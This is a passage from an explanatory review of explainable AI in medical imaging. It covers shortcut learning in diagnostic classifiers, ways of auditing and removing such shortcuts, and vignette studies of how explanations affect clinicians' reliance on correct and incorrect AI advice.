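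Two further experiments supported this account. In the first, a network trained to identify which hospital a film came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. In the second, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC on pooled films was 0.739. When Mount Sinai's rate was 99 times NIH's, the AUC on pooled films rose to 0.899 but did not improve on films from Indiana.

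Heatmaps had a minor role in exposing the shortcut. The researchers drew them for the network trained to identify the hospital, and the maps highlighted the corners of the film and the metal marker that technicians place there. But on average 36 of the 49 regions in a film were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the marker would not have hidden the source. The researchers found another cue only when they looked through the films themselves. Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of portable scanner from the wards, and its films were stored with black and white reversed.

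### Ink on skin

The clearest case involves a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe, which Winkler and colleagues tested in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with violet ink, so the team photographed 130 moles and melanomas before and after drawing on the skin.

The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles when they were unmarked and 58 when they were marked with ink, which lowered its specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. Since each lesion was compared with and without ink, the ink is the only plausible cause. Heatmaps also linked the blue marks to the false alarms, but the researchers must have suspected the ink already, because they designed the experiment around it. The study tested an approved device on photographs and did not measure how many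 patients had needless surgery.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020 researchers built thousands of AI systems to detect COVID-19 on chest images, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) used stored X-rays to study in the laboratory what such systems had learned.

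Janizek and his colleagues were suspicious because of how developers had assembled the training data. COVID-19 films were scarce, and in the worst case all the positive films came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicts the label perfectly. Suppose the COVID-19 films have a printed R in the corner and the negative films have a metal R. A network can separate the two groups by the style of the R alone, and training won't penalise it for doing so because the data contains no COVID-19 films with a metal R. Janizek told the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, that the usual techniques for reducing such associations do not work when the association is perfect.

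Most developers had published instructions for building their models instead of the models themselves, so the researchers built a representative network and audited hundreds of slightly altered versions. Performance was high on held-out films from the original collection, but accuracy fell by half on films from a second collection, which stood in for new hospitals. The films in the second collection all came from one region, and the researchers expected them to have fewer hidden differences. However, models trained on that collection lost about as much accuracy when tested on outside films.

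Shortcuts could have caused the fall, but the new patients might also have been less ill, or their doctors might have labeled the films differently. The team therefore used saliency maps. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the markers for left and right, the corners of the image or the patient's diaphragm. This gave the researchers specific cues to test. They needed many films to see the pattern, and Janizek said that on a handful of X-rays the system "might appear to behave well".

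The researchers then trained generative networks to alter a film so that a negative one looked positive, or the reverse. These counterfactual images typically flipped the original classifiers' predictions. Unlike a saliency map, a counterfactual image shows what has to change as well as where, and the classifier's response confirms that the changes affect its prediction. But a generative network may change several things at once, so the researchers isolated one cue by swapping the printed text between a positive and a negative film. They found that the classifiers' performance depended on the text.

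*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) independently found that models had high accuracy on COVID-19 X-rays from familiar sources and poor accuracy on those from new ones. DeGrave thought the models were rarely or never used clinically. Several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it in patient care or only for research.

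### Race

Doctors cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but neural networks can. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of a paper usually cited as Gichoya and colleagues (2022), investigated this because imaging models were already known to perform unequally across racial groups. The networks in this retrospective study identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. Body mass index and recorded diagnoses predicted race only slightly better than chance.

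The team then tried to find the cue. They removed each ninth of the image in turn, and performance barely changed. They filtered out the coarse structure until radiologists could not tell that the image was an X-ray, and the networks still succeeded. Five radiologists reviewed Grad-CAM maps and found no region that consistently mattered. When the researchers covered the highlighted areas, the AUC stayed above 0.86. A later method called DREAM, listed in Stanford's *All Publications*, isolated signals that account for about 15% of networks' performance on this kind of task in radiology and 42% in dermatology.

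It is less clear whether diagnostic models use race as a shortcut. In one study, researchers took a network trained to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal activity. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, which shows that the network contains information about race, but not that its diagnoses depend on it.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a more direct approach, which its authors had used on classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. They compared heatmaps of what mattered for the disease with heatmaps of what mattered for sex or race, and concluded that the classifiers used both sex and race. They used software to find a pattern in the heatmaps that no reader could have seen, but they first had to decide to test for sex and race.

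### Planted cues

In each of these cases, the investigators had a suspected cue or a drop in performance to investigate, but a developer about to release a model may have neither. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recreated the developer's situation using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, which the network sorted by bone age, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

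They checked whether a network had learned the cue by adding the cue to images the network had put in other classes and counting how many switched to the cue's class. A network counted as defective if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. They then compared saliency maps on a scale of visual similarity where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were as follows.

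| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network, tag on the film, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network, tag on the film, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Defective against clean network, no tag on the film | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a defective network processed an image containing it. They highlighted it only somewhat less when a network did not use it, so a developer could easily have rejected a sound model. With the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

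The last row represents a developer who does not know about the tag and looks only at ordinary films. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no useful warning here. The figures support this poorly for three of the four methods, because a similarity below 0.4 means the two networks' maps looked rather different. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a developer has no clean copy of the network to compare, and no map can highlight a tag that is not on the film. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues instead that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a different way to score them.

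*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports the same limit with a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch. The network mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and the Grad-CAM map of that photograph could not show why. Tracing the error back to the most influential training images revealed the patch.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The study resembled a vignette study, but without clinicians or medical images. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the researchers warned only some of them about possible false cues. These are the median ratings of the defective classifier.

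| Explanation shown | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user names, such as "tag". Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the defective classifier. The paper counts every other condition as a failure, which is slightly harsh, because explanations made people hesitate even without a warning. Unwarned participants who saw no explanation gave the clean and defective classifiers the same median rating of 4, while those who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the defective one a point lower. That lower rating was still neutral, which would not stop a hospital from using a bad model.

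### Physicians and generated images

Counterfactual images can reveal cues that nobody listed in advance. In the laboratory study *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps available to consumers, and another was an academic model whose later version had European approval.

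For each classifier, the team trained a generative network to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. The training discouraged changes that did not affect the score. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which, and described every difference in their own words.

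Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference, and dermatologists use that sign too. But the pairs also differed in the hair, texture and colour of the surrounding skin, and often in how pink the whole image was, which depends on the lighting and the camera. To check whether the tint affected the classifiers, the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 photographs by computer. Pinker images moved one classifier's output towards benign and one of the apps' towards malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. A saliency map would probably have missed this effect, because a tint covers the whole image.

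The audit can only find cues that dermatologists can see and put into words, so it would miss a cue like the one for race. Darker surrounding skin pushed the classifiers towards "malignant", but the generated images could not show whether the cause was skin tone or lighting. Nobody has measured how often such an audit misses a planted cue, so it can't be compared directly with Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

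*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* applied a similar method to eight tasks using eye photographs and chest X-rays. Its panel included experts on social influences on health, who could consider whether a visible difference reflected biology or patients' social circumstances.

These audits take a lot of expert time. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model for part of this work. The language model examines what activates each feature of a sparse autoencoder on chest X-rays and judges whether the feature is a false cue for pneumothorax. Its instructions name drains, wires, image borders and printed text as examples of false cues, knowledge that took radiologists years to collect.

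### Removing a shortcut

Once people know the cue, they can sometimes remove it from the image. When Winkler and colleagues cropped their photographs to the lesion, false alarms fell from 58 to 3 of the 107 harmless moles. Uncropped photographs without ink had produced 17 false alarms, so cropping must also have removed other distractions or made the lesion easier to classify.

Changing the training data is a more general fix. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with very unequal pneumonia rates between hospitals had an AUC of 0.641 on films from Indiana, and the one trained with equal rates had 0.732. But equalizing the rates lowered the AUC on films from the training hospitals from 0.899 to 0.739, so a developer who looked only at those films would have rejected the change. The gain in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 of the films there showed pneumonia. The model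 trained on all the available films, with the shortcut left in, did better still in Indiana, at 0.815, perhaps because the additional data helped more than the shortcut hurt.

Recent methods are designed to remove shortcuts without collecting new films. *PRISM* (2025) uses a generative model to edit chest X-rays. When the model erased medical devices from films, a classifier still classified the films as showing devices, probably because devices often appeared with fluid around the lung in the training data. After retraining with edited films included, the classifier correctly classified them as having no devices.

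*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a network to imitate the internal layers of "teacher" networks. On test images where a planted cue was equally common in both classes, it matched or beat a network trained on data without the cue. This shows the network learned to ignore a cue the researchers chose, which is easier than handling the many differences between real hospitals.

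According to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), larger pretrained networks have not solved shortcut learning. The paper proposes correcting a network's scores without changing its internal representation. Suppose 80% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, against 5% of those without. A network that detects drains will give every patient with a drain a higher score, whatever the lung looks like. Calibrating the two groups separately, as if both had the same rate of disease, removes the increase due to the drain.

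This requires someone to know which films contain the cue. The NIH collection has no drain labels, so *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) had an AI coding agent build a drain detector. The detector found every drain in its test set and had an overall accuracy of 97.1%. Labeling a known cue is therefore becoming easier. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses software that looks for affected images by their unusual explanations. The researchers then use those images to locate the cue in the network's internal activity and reduce its effect. They demonstrated this on skin, bowel and chest images and on heart tracings.

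All of these methods come from laboratory work, and most of the tests measure whether a network ignores one known cue. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison across four large X-ray collections, which found that no network design was consistently robust and that the failures depended more on the data than on the design. DeGrave and Janizek reached the same conclusion about the COVID-19 models. They advised that every hospital in a study should contribute both ill and healthy patients, so that the source of a film doesn't predict the label.

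### Alarm, diagnosis and repair

Explanations have been poor at alerting people to shortcuts, and none of the five main discoveries began with one. The first warning came from outside tests, a review of errors, unequal results between groups of patients, or people who knew how clinics mark moles and how developers had assembled their data. Physician audits with generated images are the best candidate for giving such a warning, since they revealed the classifiers' dependence on colour without anyone having to list possible shortcuts in advance. But they need specialists and thousands of images, so they suit a developer or regulator before release, not a doctor with one patient.

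Explanations are more useful for diagnosing a fault that someone already suspects. In the COVID-19 study, the drop in accuracy showed that something was wrong, and the maps and generated images narrowed the possible causes to a few that researchers could test. The planted-cue experiments show that such tests are necessary, because a heatmap can highlight a tag that the model ignores. Swapping the text or shifting the colour settled whether the model relied on that cue, which the explanation alone could not do.

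An explanation helps developers repair a model when the cue is in one place and people can name it, as with ink on skin. It helps much less when the cue is spread across the whole image, as with signs of the patient's race or of the hospital that took the image. In those cases, developers have to change the data or the training. Even if the repair seems to have worked, they need to test the model on films from a new hospital to find out whether it has switched to another shortcut.

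## What explanations add to clinicians' decisions

A clinician who uses a finished AI product has to decide, for each patient, whether to follow its advice. An explanation improves that decision if it leads the clinician to accept a correct output they would otherwise have rejected, or to reject a wrong one they would otherwise have accepted. Researchers have tested this mostly in vignette studies, by giving clinicians the same AI with and without explanations.

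### Trust, reliance and weight of advice

Many developers hope that explanations will make clinicians trust AI more. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is the clinician's belief that the model will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is how far the model's advice changes what the clinician decides. A doctor who says she distrusts a model may still copy its answer at the end of a long shift.

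When the decision is a number, researchers can measure reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

For example, a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a pregnancy is 200 days along. The model's estimate is 220 days, and she changes hers to 215. Her weight of advice is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had copied the model's. A negative value would mean she had moved her estimate away from the model's.

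A high weight of advice is desirable only if the advice is good. If the true age is 205 days, the sonographer was 5 days off and the model was 15 days off, so she should have ignored the model. Nicolson and colleagues call relying on a worse estimate over-reliance. Under-reliance is ignoring a model estimate that was closer to the truth than the clinician's. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician uses the model's estimates that are better than her own and ignores those that are worse.

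### AI with an explanation against AI without one

To measure what explanations add, researchers need to compare clinicians who see an AI's predictions and explanations with clinicians who see only the predictions. If the comparison group has no AI at all, any effect of the predictions is wrongly attributed to the explanations.

Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2024 vignette study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first without AI, then with its prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The prediction therefore accounted for most of the six-point gain that a comparison between "explainable AI" and no AI would show. The heatmap added 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind it prompted were wrong.

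Nicolson and colleagues ran a vignette study with the same three stages. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. The explanations came from a prototype model, which compares parts of each image with parts of its training images. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 past patients and compared their choices with an expert panel's. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested 76 dermatologists on photographs of melanomas and harmless moles. Their AI's explanations used dermatologists' own terms and marked the relevant part of the lesion.

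| Clinicians | Measure | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 10 sonographers (one a trainee obstetrician) | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| 8 clinicians choosing insulin doses | Average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| 76 dermatologists | Average of sensitivity and specificity | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |

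All four groups did slightly better with explanations, but only the dermatologists' gain was statistically significant. The other studies had too few participants to rule out a small benefit. Nicolson and colleagues also used a statistical test designed for two separate groups, although the same ten people took part in both stages. That mismatch usually makes a real difference harder to detect.

The dermatologists' gain is uncertain. Each of them judged 16 images, so 2.8 points is about half an image per person. They also saw every image first with plain AI and then again with explanations, and a second look may help by itself. Chanda and colleagues answer that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but the evidence they cite comes from radiology. In an earlier study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing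 melanoma* (2023), explanations significantly raised the clinicians' trust and confidence but not their accuracy.

Confidence also rose in the sonographer and insulin studies, but the sonographers' trust in the algorithm did not. Their average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale after they saw explanations, though this could be chance. Some found the explanations confusing, and one said they "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

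As a control, He and colleagues shuffled the explanations for ten cases so that the stated reasons made no medical sense, and did not tell the clinicians. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors, so the clinicians were responding to the content of the explanations. But that content may not have accurately reflected how the dosing model worked. The researchers had adjusted the explanation method, rather than the model, until the explanations agreed with medical guidelines. If the model had misused a blood glucose reading, an explanation adjusted this way could have hidden the mistake.

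### The record across 51 imaging studies

Ud Din and colleagues judged 31 of the studies in their review to be at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and eight at low risk. These figures add up to 52, but the review covered 51 studies. They rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, however well designed it was. They then recorded the direction of the results when a study used a dedicated measure, such as a trust questionnaire or a count of correct diagnoses.

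| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions are compatible with the small gains in the previous table, because the reviewers accepted comparisons with either clinicians without AI or clinicians with unexplained AI. One of the positive results they cite is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although nearly all of it came from the prediction. The 23 studies therefore show that clinicians often do better with an explained AI than without one, but not how often the explanation was responsible.

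The trust figures have a different weakness because they rely on clinicians' self-reports. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood the explanations.

Results were worst for safety, which few researchers measured. In one of the two negative studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's outputs even on cases it had misclassified. Both positive studies used explanations designed to make clinicians stop and think. One, with 16 participants, showed similar past cases, and the other, with 10, presented evidence for and against the diagnosis.

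### The emergency department deployment

In 2020 Carlile and colleagues reported on the emergency department's COVID-19 model, the only real-time deployment in the review. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the model was highly accurate, but the physicians who saw its predictions and heatmaps did not change their diagnoses.

If diagnoses stay the same, neither the prediction nor the heatmap has made them better or worse. One likely reason they stay the same is that an emergency physician has much more information than the X-ray, including the patient's symptoms and laboratory results. Participants in a vignette study often have only the image, so the AI's opinion is a larger share of their information. Vignette studies may therefore overstate how much AI advice helps or harms decisions in practice.

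Clinicians may also have had good reason to ignore the model. Other COVID-19 models from 2020 relied on text printed on the film, though there is no evidence that this one did.

However, Ud Din and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of live use at three centres, in which AI with real-time explanations significantly improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries. Like the emergency department result, this one reflects the combined effect of the prediction and explanation.

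### How an average gain can hide a loss

Explanations can affect clinicians differently depending on whether the AI is right. If the AI is right with probability p, then:

net effect = p × (effect when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (effect when the AI is wrong)

The clearest example comes from outside medicine. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 members of the public judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. A language model gave them advice based on photographs and technical data, and the researchers chose the cars so that this advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a written explanation, some saw the model's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the data, and others saw both.

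| Addition to the advice | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% | +2.9 points |
| Separate conclusions | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% | +2.2 points |

For the written explanation, the calculation is 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 = 2.9. The 2.3-point drop in overriding wrong advice was not statistically significant, so the explanations may have done no harm when the AI was wrong. But they did not help people catch its errors either, and helping people catch errors is the main safety argument for having explanations.

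The separate conclusions had a net effect of 0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1 = 2.2 points. This average was not statistically significant, but both of its parts were. People followed correct advice more often but caught fewer errors, and the average was positive only because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Participants took agreement between the two conclusions as a sign that the advice was correct, although the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the conclusions agreed.

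When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their average score, even if it doesn't help them judge the advice. To show that an explanation improves their judgement, researchers need to find that people follow correct advice more without also following wrong advice more. Mishra and colleagues found no such improvement, but they did find that people followed the AI too little overall. The four groups made the correct decision in 62% to 67% of cases, and would have reached 75% by always accepting the advice.

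A vignette study of skin disease shows the same pattern. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 people without medical training distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, with help from an AI that was right on ten of every 12 images. When the AI was right, its prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points, and the prediction with a language model's explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with the explanation. Adding the explanation therefore raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, for a net gain of 0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5, or again about 2.9 points.

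By these figures, the explanation would stop being useful if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%, because 0.58 × 4.8 is roughly 0.42 × 6.5. This threshold is approximate, since people who notice frequent errors may become more careful. But a benefit measured at one hospital may not carry over to another where the model performs worse. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, who attributes the overall gain to the AI's accuracy: "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

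The average also counts all mistakes equally, although a missed melanoma is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The losses fall on the patients whose cases the AI gets wrong. In Xu and colleagues' images, those cases tended to show atypical signs or something unexpected.

### Expertise

Doctors with less experience in a task often gain more from explanations. In the 2023 vignette study *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Susanne Gaube's group gave doctors advice with the finding marked on the X-ray. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that internal medicine and emergency physicians improved significantly, while radiologists improved only slightly. In the insulin study, junior doctors were also significantly more accurate with the explained AI than without AI, and senior doctors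 hardly changed.

Beginners have more room to improve, and a mark on the film can help them notice something a radiologist would have seen without it. But they are less able to tell when the mark is wrong. The title of the X-ray study refers only to correct advice, so it doesn't cover the effect of incorrect advice.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. The physicians gained most from the prediction alone, about 26 points, compared with 18 when a language model's explanation was added, although the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy, which the researchers attribute to their medical training.

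That conclusion may be too strong. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was correct only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to another would not have changed the score. Better evidence comes from a comparison with 320 medical students on the same task, in which more of the students than of the physicians were right only when the AI was right.

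Dermatologists do not clearly fit the pattern. Chanda and colleagues found no relation between dermatologists' years of experience and how much they benefited from explanations, but their earlier study found that those who used the skin microscope more regularly benefited more. The two studies measured experience differently, which may explain the disagreement.

### Type and timing of explanation

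In 2024 Prinster and colleagues compared two types of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. Local explanations marked the features that mattered on the patient's own film. Global explanations showed how the AI worked in general by comparing films with typical examples of each diagnosis. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results: radiologists who saw local explanations were more accurate and more willing to accept the advice, and participants were largely unaware of this influence. Being more willing to accept advice helps only when the advice is right, so this result, like the others, needs to be broken down by whether the advice was correct.

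More detailed explanations can make clinicians less accurate. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as low risk of bias, accuracy was highest with the simplest display and fell as the researchers added confidence scores and tumour locations. Three small studies of prostate MRI suggest that the kind of detail also matters. In one, radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, and in another, heatmaps did not help them detect lesions. In the third, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately with explanations based on clinical concepts.

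The format of a language model's explanation affects how well doctors use its advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several formats with radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, according to HealthManagement.org's summary, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. A list of possible diagnoses, the format doctors know best, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

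Kraft and colleagues varied when clinicians saw the explanation. Eight professional scorers marked brief awakenings in stored sleep recordings, using AI either from the start or to check their finished work. When they used it as a final check, their results on individual awakenings were about 30% better with explanations than without, though the work took longer. This is one of the largest benefits in these studies, but the explained version also displayed the AI's confidence and its decision threshold, either of which could have helped. The researchers also scored the results against the same clinical standard they had trained the AI on, which favors scorers who agree with the AI.

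Xu and colleagues also had some participants make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, while others saw the advice first. Final accuracy was about the same either way. But among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if the advice came first.

### Differences between individuals

Averages also combine people who respond in opposite ways. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of this is noise, because chance alone can easily shift a person's score on 16 images by one or two.

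The sonographers judged 65 images at each stage, and chance is unlikely to explain how much some sonographers changed. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Those who said the explanations had helped them were generally those whose errors had shrunk.

Nicolson and colleagues could not predict which clinicians would benefit from explanations. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI made no significant difference, though with ten participants the study could have detected only a strong relation. A hospital therefore has no good way to choose in advance which staff should see explanations. It could let each clinician try the AI with and without them and compare the error rates.

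### The October 2026 brain-scan result

Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, describes a randomised vignette study from 2023, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. An earlier version of the study appeared as a preprint by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised readers looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Each reader saw every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with only a prediction, and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. The AI was right on 80% of the scans.

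Yesil's main figure is an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis with explained AI compared with no AI, on only the scans that the AI got right. For a reader who is right 80% of the time without AI, that would mean an increase to about 88%. The figure cannot show what the marks added, because it includes the benefit of the prediction and leaves out any harm from wrong advice.

The preprint comes closer to answering that. It reports that the marks reduced under-reliance: readers rejected correct advice less often. Readers can only reject advice they have received, so the comparison must be with predictions shown without marks. The benefit was greatest on difficult scans that showed bleeding, where a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

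Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance. That ranking may partly reflect the AI's accuracy in the study. An AI that is right on 40 scans and wrong on ten gives readers four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. At a hospital where the same AI was right only half the time, over-reliance could easily be the greater danger, and marks that made the AI's advice more convincing could do more harm than good.

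## False reassurance when the AI is wrong

An explanation that persuades clinicians to accept good advice may also persuade them to accept bad advice. Suppose a doctor doubts an AI's report of pneumonia, but prescribes antibiotics after seeing the AI's explanation, a red patch over the patient's lung. The patch does not show that the shadow there is an infection. False reassurance is this added confidence in an output that the explanation gives no good reason to trust.

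### Telling it apart from automation bias

People also accept wrong advice that comes with no explanation. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, report two vignette experiments in which physicians saw only a label from an AI. In the first, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. The AI had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

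The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not realise this.

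Automation bias can be large even among specialists. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a vignette study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

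Researchers have to give clinicians the same wrong advice with and without an explanation to find out whether the explanation itself does harm. Suppose 100 clinicians assess a patient who does not have pneumonia, and 20 of them diagnose it without AI advice. When an AI wrongly reports pneumonia, the number rises to 35, so the advice has misled 15 more. If adding a heatmap to that advice lowers the number to 25, the heatmap has given some protection. If the number stays at 35, the heatmap has failed to protect. The heatmap itself has done harm only if the number rises above 35, say to 45.

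Xu and colleagues' melanoma study made this comparison and found harm among laypeople, but the evidence from clinicians is less clear.

### The JAMA study of biased models

In a randomised vignette study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians notice that a model was relying on the wrong cue. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous loss of lung function, and saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage, often from smoking) had contributed to the respiratory failure.

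Each clinician assessed two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps. Baseline accuracy, without AI, was 73.0%.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which the researchers trained to predict age from X-rays but presented to clinicians as predicting pneumonia. It therefore gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, whatever the state of their lungs. For one patient without pneumonia, its heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. For a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap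 highlighted the lung.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction alone | Change in accuracy, prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (the table's figures differ slightly because of rounding). The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heatmaps may have undone a fair part of the harm from the biased models or added a little to it. The study shows that heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians, but it does not show that they made matters worse.

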